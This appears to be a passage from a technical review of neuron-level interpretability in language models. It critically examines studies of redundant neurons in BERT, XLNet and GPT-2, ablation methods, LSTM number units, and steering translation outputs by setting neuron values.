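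Durrani and colleagues also compared the top neurons with random ones, setting all but 20% of the activations to zero without retraining the classifier. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90.2% with the top neurons and 28.5% with random ones. For supertagging, it was 75.1% and 71.1%. They take the small gap in supertagging as a sign that syntax is spread widely. The large gap for parts of speech doesn't show that this information is concentrated, however, because masking without retraining exaggerates such gaps.

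Small sets of neurons have a clear advantage because the classifier memorises less. For parts of speech in BERT, the classifier's selectivity (its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels) was 31.7 points with 400 neurons and 14.5 points with all of them.

Within each task, some labels, such as interjections and the word "to", again needed far fewer neurons than others, such as plural proper nouns. XLNet used fewer neurons per label than the other models but a similar total for each task, so each of its neurons tends to be used for fewer labels, while BERT's are more often used for several. BERT's top neurons came from all its layers, whereas XLNet's and T-ELMo's top neurons for parts of speech came mostly from the lower layers.

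Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied one grammatical attribute and one layer at a time. Averaged over 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 dimensions in multilingual BERT's last layer were needed to capture an attribute, compared with about 10 dimensions in the older fastText vectors. The two best fastText dimensions provided 30.6% of the information needed to determine an attribute completely, about twice as much as BERT's two best. With 50 dimensions, the difference fell to 5.3 percentage points. BERT's information was more concentrated than fastText's in the Indic languages, and with 50 dimensions BERT carried more information about animacy, gender and number.

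A count of 35 for tense is also compatible with Durrani and colleagues' 400 for part-of-speech tags, because tense is a single distinction and a part-of-speech tag set contains dozens. Both counts depend on the axes and could be much higher for a rotated copy of the same network. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' counts may also be too high for some attributes, because their Gaussian probe can miss dimensions with other distributions.

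More recent results also suggest that many sets of neurons can carry the same information. In the 2026 study of machine-written text, different selection methods picked sets of neurons that overlapped little, as expected if far more neurons are informative than a classifier needs.

### How many of BERT's neurons are redundant

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi and colleagues call a neuron redundant if it duplicates others or if a task doesn't need it, and they measured the two separately. Their search for duplicates had five steps:

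1. They ran the model on about 44,000 tokens and recorded all 9,984 hidden-state dimensions on each.
2. For every pair of neurons x and y, about 50 million pairs in all, they calculated the correlation ρ and a distance, d(x, y) = 1 − |ρ(x, y)|.
3. They started with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, up to a threshold.
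4. They kept one random neuron from each cluster.
5. They trained classifiers on the remaining neurons for 11 tasks and compared the accuracy with that of all the neurons.

At a threshold of 0.7, they report that 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's can be removed without any loss of average accuracy. BERT's average was 88.2% after the removal, compared with 88.3% for the full set. But BERT's 85% is an average over all 11 tasks, while XLNet's 92% covers only the four that label individual words. Both models lose about 85% of their neurons when averaged over all 11 tasks, and about 92% over the four word-level tasks. The clustering therefore gives no reason to think that XLNet has more duplicate neurons than BERT.

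A distance of 0.7 also means a correlation of only 0.3, so one neuron predicts 9% of the other's variance. Because the method uses average distances, a cluster can contain pairs with even lower correlations. Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.8, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.2. A and B merge first, at a distance of 0.2. C's average distance from the two is then (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65, which is below 0.7, so C joins them. If B is the neuron kept, it represents C despite predicting only 4% of C's variance.

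These are the results for parts of speech in BERT at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Equivalent correlation | Neurons kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | | 9,984 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6,841 | 95.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,556 | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,215 | 96.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 96.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 764 | 96.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 443 | 95.6% |

Near-copies, with correlations of around 0.9, account for about a third of BERT's neurons on this task but only a tenth of XLNet's. The much higher figures come from grouping neurons that are only loosely related. Accuracy hardly changes even when the threshold is so loose that most of the grouped neurons have little in common, which suggests that the task is too easy to show what is lost when neurons are removed.

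Dalvi and colleagues don't report how well a random subset of the same size performs. Fan and colleagues later averaged 92% accuracy with 100 random BERT dimensions, though on simpler tasks, which suggests that 792 random neurons might do nearly as well as 792 from separate clusters. Without this comparison, Dalvi and colleagues' result shows that about 800 neurons are enough for a classifier, but not that the other 9,000 duplicate them.

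Another possible explanation is that the clusters group copies of the same dimension from different layers. The study counts each of the running vector's 768 dimensions 13 times, and a dimension's value in one layer should resemble its value in the next. If each cluster consisted of one dimension at all 13 depths, there would be 768 clusters, and keeping one neuron per cluster would remove 12 out of 13, or 92%, which is the figure the study reports. On the word-level tasks, the number of clusters falls steeply at first and then levels off close to 768, at 748 to 795 for BERT and 762 to 833 for XLNet, at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8.

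The match could be partly coincidental, and confirming it would require checking which neurons are in each cluster. Dalvi and colleagues did find that, at the stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contain neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers. They conclude that making layers narrower may be a better way to compress a model than removing whole layers. This doesn't follow if most clusters track one dimension through several layers, because the redundancy is then between layers rather than within them.

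To measure redundancy for a particular task, the paper ranked all the neurons with Linguistic Correlation Analysis and looked for the smallest set that kept 97% of the full accuracy. In BERT, this ranged from 10 neurons for recognising duplicate questions to 750 for chunking, so at least 92% of the neurons were unnecessary for each task. The paper's summary says there is no loss, but the sets were allowed to lose up to 3% of the full accuracy. For part-of-speech tagging, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.3%, which is about a third more errors.

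The smallest sets of neurons came from sentence-level tasks, for which Dalvi and colleagues used copies of BERT fine-tuned on each task. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network so that a simple classifier can read the answer from a single vector. The finding that ten neurons are enough to recognise duplicate questions is therefore not very surprising, and it is weak evidence of how the original BERT represents meaning.

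Many layers also carry the same information. When Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers to tag parts of speech from one layer at a time, 11 of BERT's 13 layers each came within 1% of the accuracy of all 13 together. No single layer came that close on the smallest dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who only needs part-of-speech tags can therefore stop after BERT's second transformer layer and keep 300 neurons, which lowers accuracy by 1.3 points.

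These experiments run BERT with all its neurons intact and give the classifier only some of their activations. A neuron that the classifier does not need may still be essential for computing the other neurons' activations.

### Near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2

In circuits research, Gurnee and colleagues found that many universal MLP neurons in GPT2-medium had near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. This surprised them, because duplicates seem to waste capacity. If two neurons always have the same activation, one could write the sum of what they both write to the residual stream, freeing the other for something else.

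They consider five explanations:

- **Weight decay.** Training penalises large weights, which may encourage a model to split one neuron's work between several.
- **Dropout.** This encourages backups, but these models apply it to the MLP layer's output, not to its neurons.
- **Leftovers.** Some neurons may have been useful earlier in training and never found a new role.
- **Rare features.** Neurons may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones.
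- **Ensembling.** Each neuron may detect the same feature with its own errors, so that together they are more accurate.

To distinguish between these possibilities, Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights. They found very few neurons with nearly identical input or output weights, and took this as support for rare features and ensembling. They also found that weights were much more similar among universal neurons than among others, so duplication may be a fairly small effect across the network.

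Weight decay gives two copies of a neuron little advantage over one. It penalizes the squared length of a neuron's input and output weights. If these are 1 and 4, the total is 5. If two copies replace the neuron and each writes half as much, each copy's output weights have a squared length of 1, so the total is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. But a single ReLU neuron can also reach a total of 4 by making its input weights larger and its output weights smaller, so that both have a squared length of 2. GeLU behaves similarly for large activations.

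The neurons for the start marker also seem unlikely to be leftovers from earlier in training. Gurnee and colleagues found that many of the neurons with the largest weights are of this type, and weight decay should have shrunk those weights if the neurons were no longer useful.

Near-duplicate neurons may differ in rare features, which fits the observation that near-duplicates for single words sometimes responded differently to variants such as "on" with and without a capital letter. Ensembling is also a plausible explanation because averaging reduces errors. If four neurons each represent a feature with an independent error of variance 1, their average has an error variance of 0.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to about 0.63. Averaging neurons with nearly identical errors barely reduces the error, so ensembling explains imperfect duplicates better than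 exact ones.

### Sparsity and model size

A larger model could use its extra neurons to give more features a neuron of their own, or to represent more features without concentrating any of them in fewer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) compared the seven Pythia models and found that, on average, representations became sparser with size, meaning that a probe using few neurons could do better in a larger model.

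The average combines several different patterns. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or appeared in some models but not others, with no clear trend. Splitting can make the original feature look more spread out. If a small model had one neuron for sport and a larger one had separate neurons for football, tennis and cricket, a one-neuron probe for sport would do worse in the larger model, even though its neurons would be more specific.

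Part of the average trend could also come from the search itself. An MLP layer in the 1-billion-parameter model has four times as many neurons as one in the smallest model, so there are more candidates when probing selects the best neuron. The tested features can also become sparser without most neurons becoming easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues cite a finding by Bills and colleagues that fewer neurons have good explanations in larger models. Both can be true, because probing selects the best neuron for a known feature, while an average over explanations includes every neuron. Pythia's largest model is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in today's models.

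### How neurons can be redundant in a crowded network

The redundancy results seem to conflict with superposition, the idea that a network has too few neurons for its features. If BERT can do without 85% of its neurons, it is unclear why features in any network would need to share them. The conflict may arise partly because the two claims concern different kinds of neurons, but this explains at most part of it. The redundancy study counted hidden-state dimensions, and the best evidence for superposition comes from MLP neurons, but circuits researchers found apparent duplicates among MLP neurons too.

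Distinguishing neurons that are redundant for one feature from neurons that are redundant for all features resolves most of the conflict over redundancy in a particular task. If a layer of 100 neurons represents 1,000 features, with 10 neurons for each feature, a test of any single feature will find that 90% of the neurons are redundant. Yet if the features are spread evenly, every neuron helps to represent 100 of them, so no neuron is redundant for the whole set.

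Eleven tasks are a very small sample of what a language model represents. Part-of-speech tagging distinguishes 44 labels, and most of the sentence-level tasks require only a yes or no. None tests whether BERT still has information about a particular town or technical term after most of its neurons are removed. The evidence that a small subset of neurons is enough for these tasks is convincing, but it doesn't show that the subset could fill in missing words, which BERT was trained to do.

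Two neurons can be highly correlated without being copies. Suppose both respond to a common feature, present on 10% of tokens, and each responds equally strongly to a rare feature of its own, present on 0.1%. If the features are independent, the neurons have a correlation of about 0.99, so the redundancy study would merge them even at its strictest threshold. Discarding one would lose its rare feature. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would probably not appear in a sample of 44,000.

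Loose clustering can also lose the benefit of averaging several noisy neurons. If a feature and each neuron's independent error have the same variance, two neurons that detect the feature have a correlation of 0.5. A distance threshold of 0.7 would group such neurons together and keep only one. Its error variance would be four times that of an average over four of them. This might not affect a classifier on an easy task, but it could make the network's own predictions less reliable.

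Dead neurons are harder to reconcile with the idea that layers have too few neurons for their features. Voita and colleagues found most of them in OPT's early layers, and the Pythia study also found the most evidence of superposition in early layers. OPT uses ReLU, which gives a neuron no training signal while it is inactive, so a dead neuron may be stuck rather than unneeded. Superposition can therefore occur in a layer with dead neurons if features have to share the active ones. But if a model performs well with most of a layer inactive, a lack of neurons can't be the only limit on how many features that layer represents.

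## What happens when neurons are removed

If a classifier can predict a property from a few neurons, those neurons carry information about it, but the network may not use that information. Ablation tests whether the network relies on those neurons, but the result depends on the value that replaces their activations, the inputs used for the test, and whether other neurons can perform the same function.

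### Zero and mean ablation

The main alternative to replacing an activation with zero is to use the neuron's mean activation over a large sample of inputs. Suppose a neuron has activation a and mean μ, and feeds into a later neuron with weight w. Its contribution there is

wa = wμ + w(a − μ)

The term wμ is the same for every input, so w(a − μ) contains all the variation in the neuron's contribution across inputs. Mean ablation removes only w(a − μ), while zero ablation removes both terms.

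The difference between mean ablation and zero ablation matters most for neurons whose mean is far from zero. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on singular nouns and 11 on plural ones. If the two are equally common, mean ablation erases the distinction while changing the activation by only 0.5. Zero ablation also erases it, but changes the activation by 10 or 11. If the network then breaks down, the cause may be the loss of a constant that later layers depend on rather than the loss of information about number.

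Zero isn't always a neutral value. Dalvi and colleagues' position neuron, for example, is near zero only in the middle of a sentence. Setting it to zero throughout gives every word the value of a word in the middle, so the model receives false information about position instead of none.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared zero ablation with mean ablation in an appendix to *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They warn that replacing a neuron's activation with a value it rarely takes could by itself cause a large drop in performance. In their image classifiers, mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation. This may be because the networks use ReLU, so many units are often exactly zero. The same argument doesn't apply to BERT's hidden-state dimensions, where zero has no special status.

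### Erasing neurons from translation models

Bau and colleagues ran the whole encoder as usual, then set the chosen neurons to zero in the hidden states of all the source words before the decoder started. Their test therefore measures what the decoder uses, not what the encoder needs to compute its own states. These are the losses for an English-Spanish model with 500 neurons:

| Removed | BLEU points lost |
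|---|---|
| Top 50 neurons by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg | 15 to 20 |
| Bottom 50 neurons by the same rankings | 2 to 3 |
| Top 5 SVCCA directions | 15 |

Neurons with counterparts in other models matter more to the translation than neurons without counterparts. The experiment didn't test removing 50 random neurons, though, so we can't tell whether the top neurons are unusually important or the bottom ones unusually unimportant.

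Bau and colleagues removed SVCCA directions by projecting each vector onto the remaining directions. Removing five directions did about as much damage as removing 50 neurons. This makes sense if much of the information is spread across neurons. If 100 neurons each carry an equal share of a feature, zeroing ten of them leaves 90% of it, while removing the direction along which all 100 vary together removes it entirely. The top SVCCA directions mostly identify particular words, and translation depends heavily on that information.

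Dalvi and colleagues got similar results in their 2018 study with about 2,000 neurons per encoder. Removing the top 50 neurons in their cross-model ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. In their language models, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, also rose much faster when they removed the top-ranked neurons first.

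Dalvi and colleagues then removed neurons in the order given by Linguistic Correlation Analysis for parts of speech or semantic tags. This hurt translation less than removing neurons from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. Removing the neurons for semantic tags did slightly more damage than removing those for parts of speech. Dalvi and colleagues expected the linguistic orderings to do less damage than the cross-model ranking, because translation also depends on information that a part-of-speech probe isn't trained to find, such as word position. The probe may also have selected neurons that the decoder doesn't use, and BLEU scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

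### Number units in a language model

A test of one specific skill can show more than BLEU. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), by Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, tested subject-verb agreement in an LSTM with 1,300 units in two layers, trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. After "the boys near the car", the model should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then set each unit to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the model still gave the correct verb the higher probability.

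Two units stood out, numbers 776 and 988. They were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences, where a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. These are some of the accuracies in per cent, with a dash where the drop was less than 10%:

| Sentence | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 100 | – | – |
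| "the boys greet" | 100 | – | – |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "the boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing unit 988 had no comparable effect on natural sentences, so a researcher who tested only those would have found only unit 776.

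Removing any single unit did not harm accuracy on the simplest sentences, because other units can also supply the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten units that represent the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of the same size (they tried 1,000). These units can supply the right number in "the boys greet", but not in "the boys near the car greet", where the most recent noun is "car".

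The weights help explain how the two long-range units avoid this mistake. To keep the subject's number past the word "car", a unit needs its f gate close to 1, to keep the old memory, and its i gate close to 0, to let nothing new in. Unit 1150 becomes more active between the subject and the verb, and its connections to 776 and 988 push both gates in these directions. The connections to the f gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average, and those to the i gates are 16 and 7 below it. Removing 1150 together with other units that track sentence structure reduced accuracy on most of the tested sentence types with an intervening noun.

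This is some of the best evidence for the role of single neurons in a language model, because the activations, the weights and the effects of removing neurons all support the same explanation. The main findings also held when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the model with different random seeds and settings.

### Removing the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues had found in 2017. A sentiment classifier was almost as accurate without the neuron, and sometimes perhaps more accurate. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron.

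Donnelly and Roegiest's result concerns what a classifier needs, not what the language model uses to write a review. Many neurons can carry information about sentiment even if the model relies mainly on one of them. Radford and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to the neuron's role in the model, because fixing the neuron's value changed the sentiment of the generated reviews.

### Removing neurons from GPT-type models

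Gurnee and colleagues (2023) set single context neurons to zero on every token and measured the model's loss on different kinds of text. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%.

The larger model has about 43 times as many MLP neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the larger one may well have many more neurons that help with French, each less important. The effect on a few tokens can also be large even when the percentage is small, because the loss is averaged over all tokens.

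The loss on other kinds of text hardly changed, so the damage was specific to French. This is weaker independent confirmation than it seems, because the neuron is nearly inactive outside French and setting it to zero there changes almost nothing.

Nandan and colleagues removed large groups of neurons from GPT-2 small. They set all the universal neurons to zero, then all the others, and measured the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions:

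KL(P‖Q) = mean over tokens of Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of next token x before and after the removal. The divergence is zero if the predictions don't change. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Removing the others reportedly changed them very little.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, of which about 2,100 (5.7%) are universal and almost 35,000 are not. Taken literally, the result means that the model hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which would be remarkable and needs independent confirmation.

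The paper doesn't describe a control group matched for size, layer or typical activation. Random groups of 2,100 non-universal neurons from the same layers would be a better comparison. Matching the layers is especially important because the first layer has a large effect, so the difference may partly reflect where the universal neurons are. The experiment supports the claim that universal neurons are important as a group, but it doesn't show that the other neurons are unimportant.

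### Overall accuracy and single classes

When the translation researchers began their work, Morcos and colleagues had just cast doubt on the study of selective neurons. For each unit in several image classifiers, they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured the loss. (In their larger networks, a unit is a whole feature map, which contains one detector's responses across the image.)

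Selective units were no more important than others. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095 in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. In one that recognised small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through their most selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even be harmful. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as a texture or an object part.

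Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring accuracy for each class separately. One unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in the average.

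For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one of the 365 classes by more than ten points. Looking only at the worst-affected class can exaggerate the damage, because some drops will be due to chance. But chance should also produce gains of similar size in other classes, and Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy, but they found that it predicts the largest drop in any single class quite well. The two studies therefore agree on what both measured, but they disagree about whether a unit has to matter to the whole task to be worth studying. In translation, a neuron that responds to months could be essential for translating dates and still have almost no effect on BLEU.

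### Information a model carries but does not use

The second pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe is assuming that a model uses whatever a probe can read. To test this, they changed some of the hidden-state dimensions in one layer of multilingual BERT and let the remaining layers predict the word. They didn't hide any words, so the unaltered model only had to reproduce a word already in its input.

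Zeroing neurons had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not make the model wrong more often. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and". With 600 or more dimensions set to zero, it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. Zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking sometimes worked better than zeroing them from the top. This test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one because the model has so much spare information about a visible word.

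They therefore moved the neurons towards a different value of the property. To turn a past-tense verb into a present-tense one, they changed each selected neuron k by

hₖ ← hₖ + αₖ [q(present)ₖ − q(past)ₖ]

where q is the average vector for words with that tense, and αₖ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking, up to a maximum of 8. They counted a success if the model predicted a different form of the same word, such as "made" for "makes". A change from "makes" to "prepared" didn't count, because it also changes the word. The share of such successes among all predictions is their "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV) score, a lemma being a word's dictionary form.

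For Spanish gender in layer 2, changing the top 50 neurons in the PROBELESS ranking gave a CLWV score of 37%, with errors of any kind on 49% of words. Setting the same neurons to zero gave a CLWV score of 0% and errors on only 1% of words, so a removal test alone would have suggested that these neurons hardly matter.

These are the CLWV scores for layer 12 at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in brackets:

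| Property | Linguistic Correlation Analysis | Gaussian probe | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was best at finding small sets of neurons for a probe but worst here. PROBELESS, which had usually come third with a probe, did best in most cases. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model carries and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

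However, the comparison favours PROBELESS, which ranks neurons by the difference between the two averages. The intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of that same difference, so PROBELESS selects the neurons that will move furthest. It also caused more errors of other kinds than the other rankings, as expected from a larger disturbance. A fairer test would move each set of neurons by the same total distance. The general warning about probes doesn't depend on this comparison, since half of a layer's dimensions can carry readable information that the model doesn't need when it reproduces a word.

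### What a removal test can establish

A drop in performance shows that the trained network depends on the neuron having its normal value instead of the replacement, but not what the neuron represents. Fifty neurons whose removal lowers the score by 20 BLEU points could carry word identity, position or grammar, or supply a constant that the decoder needs. Lakretz and colleagues could infer much more about what unit 776 represents because removing it affected plural subjects but not singular ones in otherwise identical sentences.

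Another useful check is to remove something of the same size that should be irrelevant. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removed a set of emotion directions from two language models. Accuracy on a collection of tweets fell by more than nine points in both models, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point. But emotion directions may account for much more of a vector than random ones. The study therefore added a control that scales down the emotion removal for each example until it takes away as much of the vector as the random removal does.

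An experiment can also measure the effect of a removal too close to where the removal takes place. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a positive-negative direction from three language models and reports that sentiment accuracy fell by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions of matched size barely lowered it. The paper measured accuracy with a separate classifier, trained on the unaltered activations of the layer where the direction was removed. The drop shows that the classifier depended on the direction, but the model's later layers may not depend on it.

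*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set the highest-ranked MLP neurons in each layer to zero and measured how strongly the residual stream pointed in an emotion's direction. Zeroing two to four neurons per layer produced most of the effect, and zeroing up to 128 added little. This part of the study shows which neurons write to that direction, but it does not test whether the model's text becomes less emotional.

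If removing a neuron has no effect, the network can do without it while everything else is in place, but the neuron may still be in use. If two neurons carry the same information and either one is enough, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the information. Testing every pair would reveal this, but even Lakretz and colleagues' small model has about 844,000 pairs of units, and a backup may involve more than two neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes the same objection to the studies of selective units, and notes that removing several units at once had suggested that selectivity is useful after all.

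Removing neurons from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to develop such neurons. To test that, researchers have to intervene during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises selective units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first few passes through the training data, which a removal test at the end of training would miss.

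## Changing a model's output by setting neuron values

Removing a neuron can show that a model depends on it, but setting the neuron to a chosen value is a more demanding test because the researcher has to predict how the output will change. Radford and colleagues set the value of their sentiment neuron in 2017, and Bau and colleagues tried the same method on translation in 2018.

Another aim of setting neuron values was to fix gender errors in translation. Turkish uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned a Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor" and one about a nurse into "she is a nurse". If a user knows the correct gender from another source, changing a few neurons might correct the translation.

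### The control protocol

The experiment had five steps:

1. **Tag.** They used spaCy to label words in the English sentences and in their reference translations for tense, number or gender.
2. **Align.** An alignment program, trained on 2 million sentences, matched each English word to its counterpart in the translation.
3. **Find neurons.** For each hidden-state coordinate of the encoder, a Gaussian mixture model predicted the property of the translated word from the neuron's activation on the English word.
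4. **Set values.** The encoder processed the sentence as usual. On each word with the property, they then replaced the activations of the best k neurons with a value α and let the decoder write the translation.
5. **Check.** They tagged and aligned the new translation, and counted a success if the English word's counterpart had the desired property.

Step 3 uses the translated word because English nouns have no grammatical gender. The encoder still learns Spanish gender. One neuron in an English-Spanish model is strongly positive on "islands" and "activities", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative on "states" and "principles", whose translations are masculine.

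The value in step 4 is

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where the paper defines μ₁ as the neuron's mean activation for the property they change from, and μ₂ as its mean for the property they change to. Read literally, a positive β moves the neuron the wrong way. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense ones, and the goal is to turn past into present. With β = 1, α is −0.4 + (−0.4 − 0.2) = −1.0, which is further from the present than before. With β = −1, α is 0.2, the present-tense mean, and with β = −2 it is 0.8. Bau and colleagues must have either used negative values of β or accidentally swapped the two means in their description. Both versions cover the same range of values, so the slip doesn't affect the results.

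### Success rates

These are the best results for an English-Spanish model:

| Change | Neurons set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

For tense, the paper also reports how the translated words were tagged:

| Original tense | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 |
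| Present | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 |

The 67% is 820 out of 1,225, and the 49% is 1,586 out of 3,235. Only 7% of the past-tense verbs and 8% of the present-tense ones kept their original tense, so the two directions differ mainly in how often the verb's counterpart had no tense, an outcome Bau and colleagues call a partial success. Some of these tenseless counterparts probably have nothing to do with the neuron, since a Spanish translation often replaces an English verb with an infinitive or a noun. The paper gives no counts for unmodified translations, so we can't tell how many.

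At the best success rate for tense, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. This may overstate the damage, because the reference translations keep the original tense, so even a perfect change would lower the score. The success rate may also be too high, because it counts any word with the right tense, even if the verb is wrong. In addition, the protocol mentions only one set of sentences, so the same sentences may have been used both to choose the neuron and its value and to measure success.

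### One sentence in five languages

The test sentence "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" shows what the change does. The French model normally translates it as "Le Comité a appuyé les efforts des autorités". When Bau and colleagues set the tense neuron to −20 on the word "supported" and left everything else alone, the decoder wrote "Le Comité appuie les efforts des autorités", with the verb in the present. They did the same in the other languages:

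| Target language | Neuron set to | New verb means |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10 | "supports" |
| French | −20 | "supports" |
| Russian | −1 | "supports" |
| Spanish | −3 | "was supporting" |
| Spanish | 0 | "supports" |
| Chinese | −50 | "is supporting" |

The signs fit the cross-model comparison, in which the Arabic neuron's French, Russian and Chinese counterparts had negative correlations with it.

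The sizes of the values are more of a problem, because a hidden-state coordinate of an LSTM always lies between −1 and 1, so the encoder could never produce 10, −20 or −50. Bau and colleagues attribute the large value used for Chinese to the language usually not marking tense. Large values may also be needed because the decoder receives a weighted average over all the source words, which dilutes a change to one of them.

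In Spanish, setting the neuron to zero, which would normally count as erasing it, produced the present tense rather than a verb without a tense.

Much smaller values were enough for a grammatical-number neuron in an English-Spanish model. The model normally translates "The interested parties" as "Las partes interesadas". Setting the neuron to 0.125 on "parties" produced the correct singular, "La parte interesada". The article and adjective also became singular, although only the activation on the noun had been changed. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's ability to produce correct Spanish. At 0.25, the translation became "Cuestion interesada" ("interested question"), and at 0.5 it became "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless. They describe all these examples as cherry-picked.

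### Whether number and gender are more distributed

Bau and colleagues' results only weakly support their suggestion that number and gender were harder to control than tense because they are spread over more neurons. If the rest of the information was in other neurons, setting more than five should have helped, but it didn't. This isn't decisive, since they chose each neuron separately and changing many at once may damage the translation. But one neuron in the English-Spanish model identifies plural nouns with an F1 score of 0.87, while the tense neuron in the English-Arabic model scores only 0.56. These scores are only roughly comparable because the models and labels differ, but they don't suggest that number is less concentrated than tense.

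Antverg and Belinkov's experiments on multilingual BERT fit the explanation better. With all three of their rankings, changing grammatical number in Spanish took more hidden-state dimensions than changing tense in English.

Information about grammatical number may also be spread over several words rather than several neurons. In "these parties are", the determiner and the verb both show that the noun is plural. The protocol changes only the noun's activations, so the decoder can still get the original number from the other words. By contrast, English usually marks tense only on the verb.

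Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder can change the gender only by choosing another noun. It did this for "questions", where the masculine "temas" and the feminine "cuestiones" are both good translations. For "parties", the masculine alternative was "partidos", which usually means political parties. Many nouns have no synonym of the other gender, so the low success rate for gender may reflect Spanish vocabulary more than the model's neurons. Changing the gender of such nouns is also a different task from choosing between "he" and "she", so the experiment provides little evidence about the bias that motivated it.

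Sajjad and colleagues leave out these difficulties in their survey. They report that the group successfully changed translations from present to past tense, the less successful direction, and controlled number and gender, but they don't give the success rates.

### Expert units

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), Suau and colleagues extended the idea from single words to the topic of a text. They looked for "expert units" for 1,641 concepts, most of them senses of words. They treated each neuron's activation as a score for whether a sentence contains the concept, and ranked the neurons by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a neuron's four highest activations are on sentences about football, football, cooking and football, in that order, and there are no other football sentences. Precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three football sentences, so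 the average precision is about 0.92.

To make GPT2-L write about football, they fixed the values of the top 50 units, or 0.012% of the 414,720 they had analysed. That total is more than twice the model's 184,320 MLP neurons because it also includes outputs of the attention blocks and other parts of each layer.

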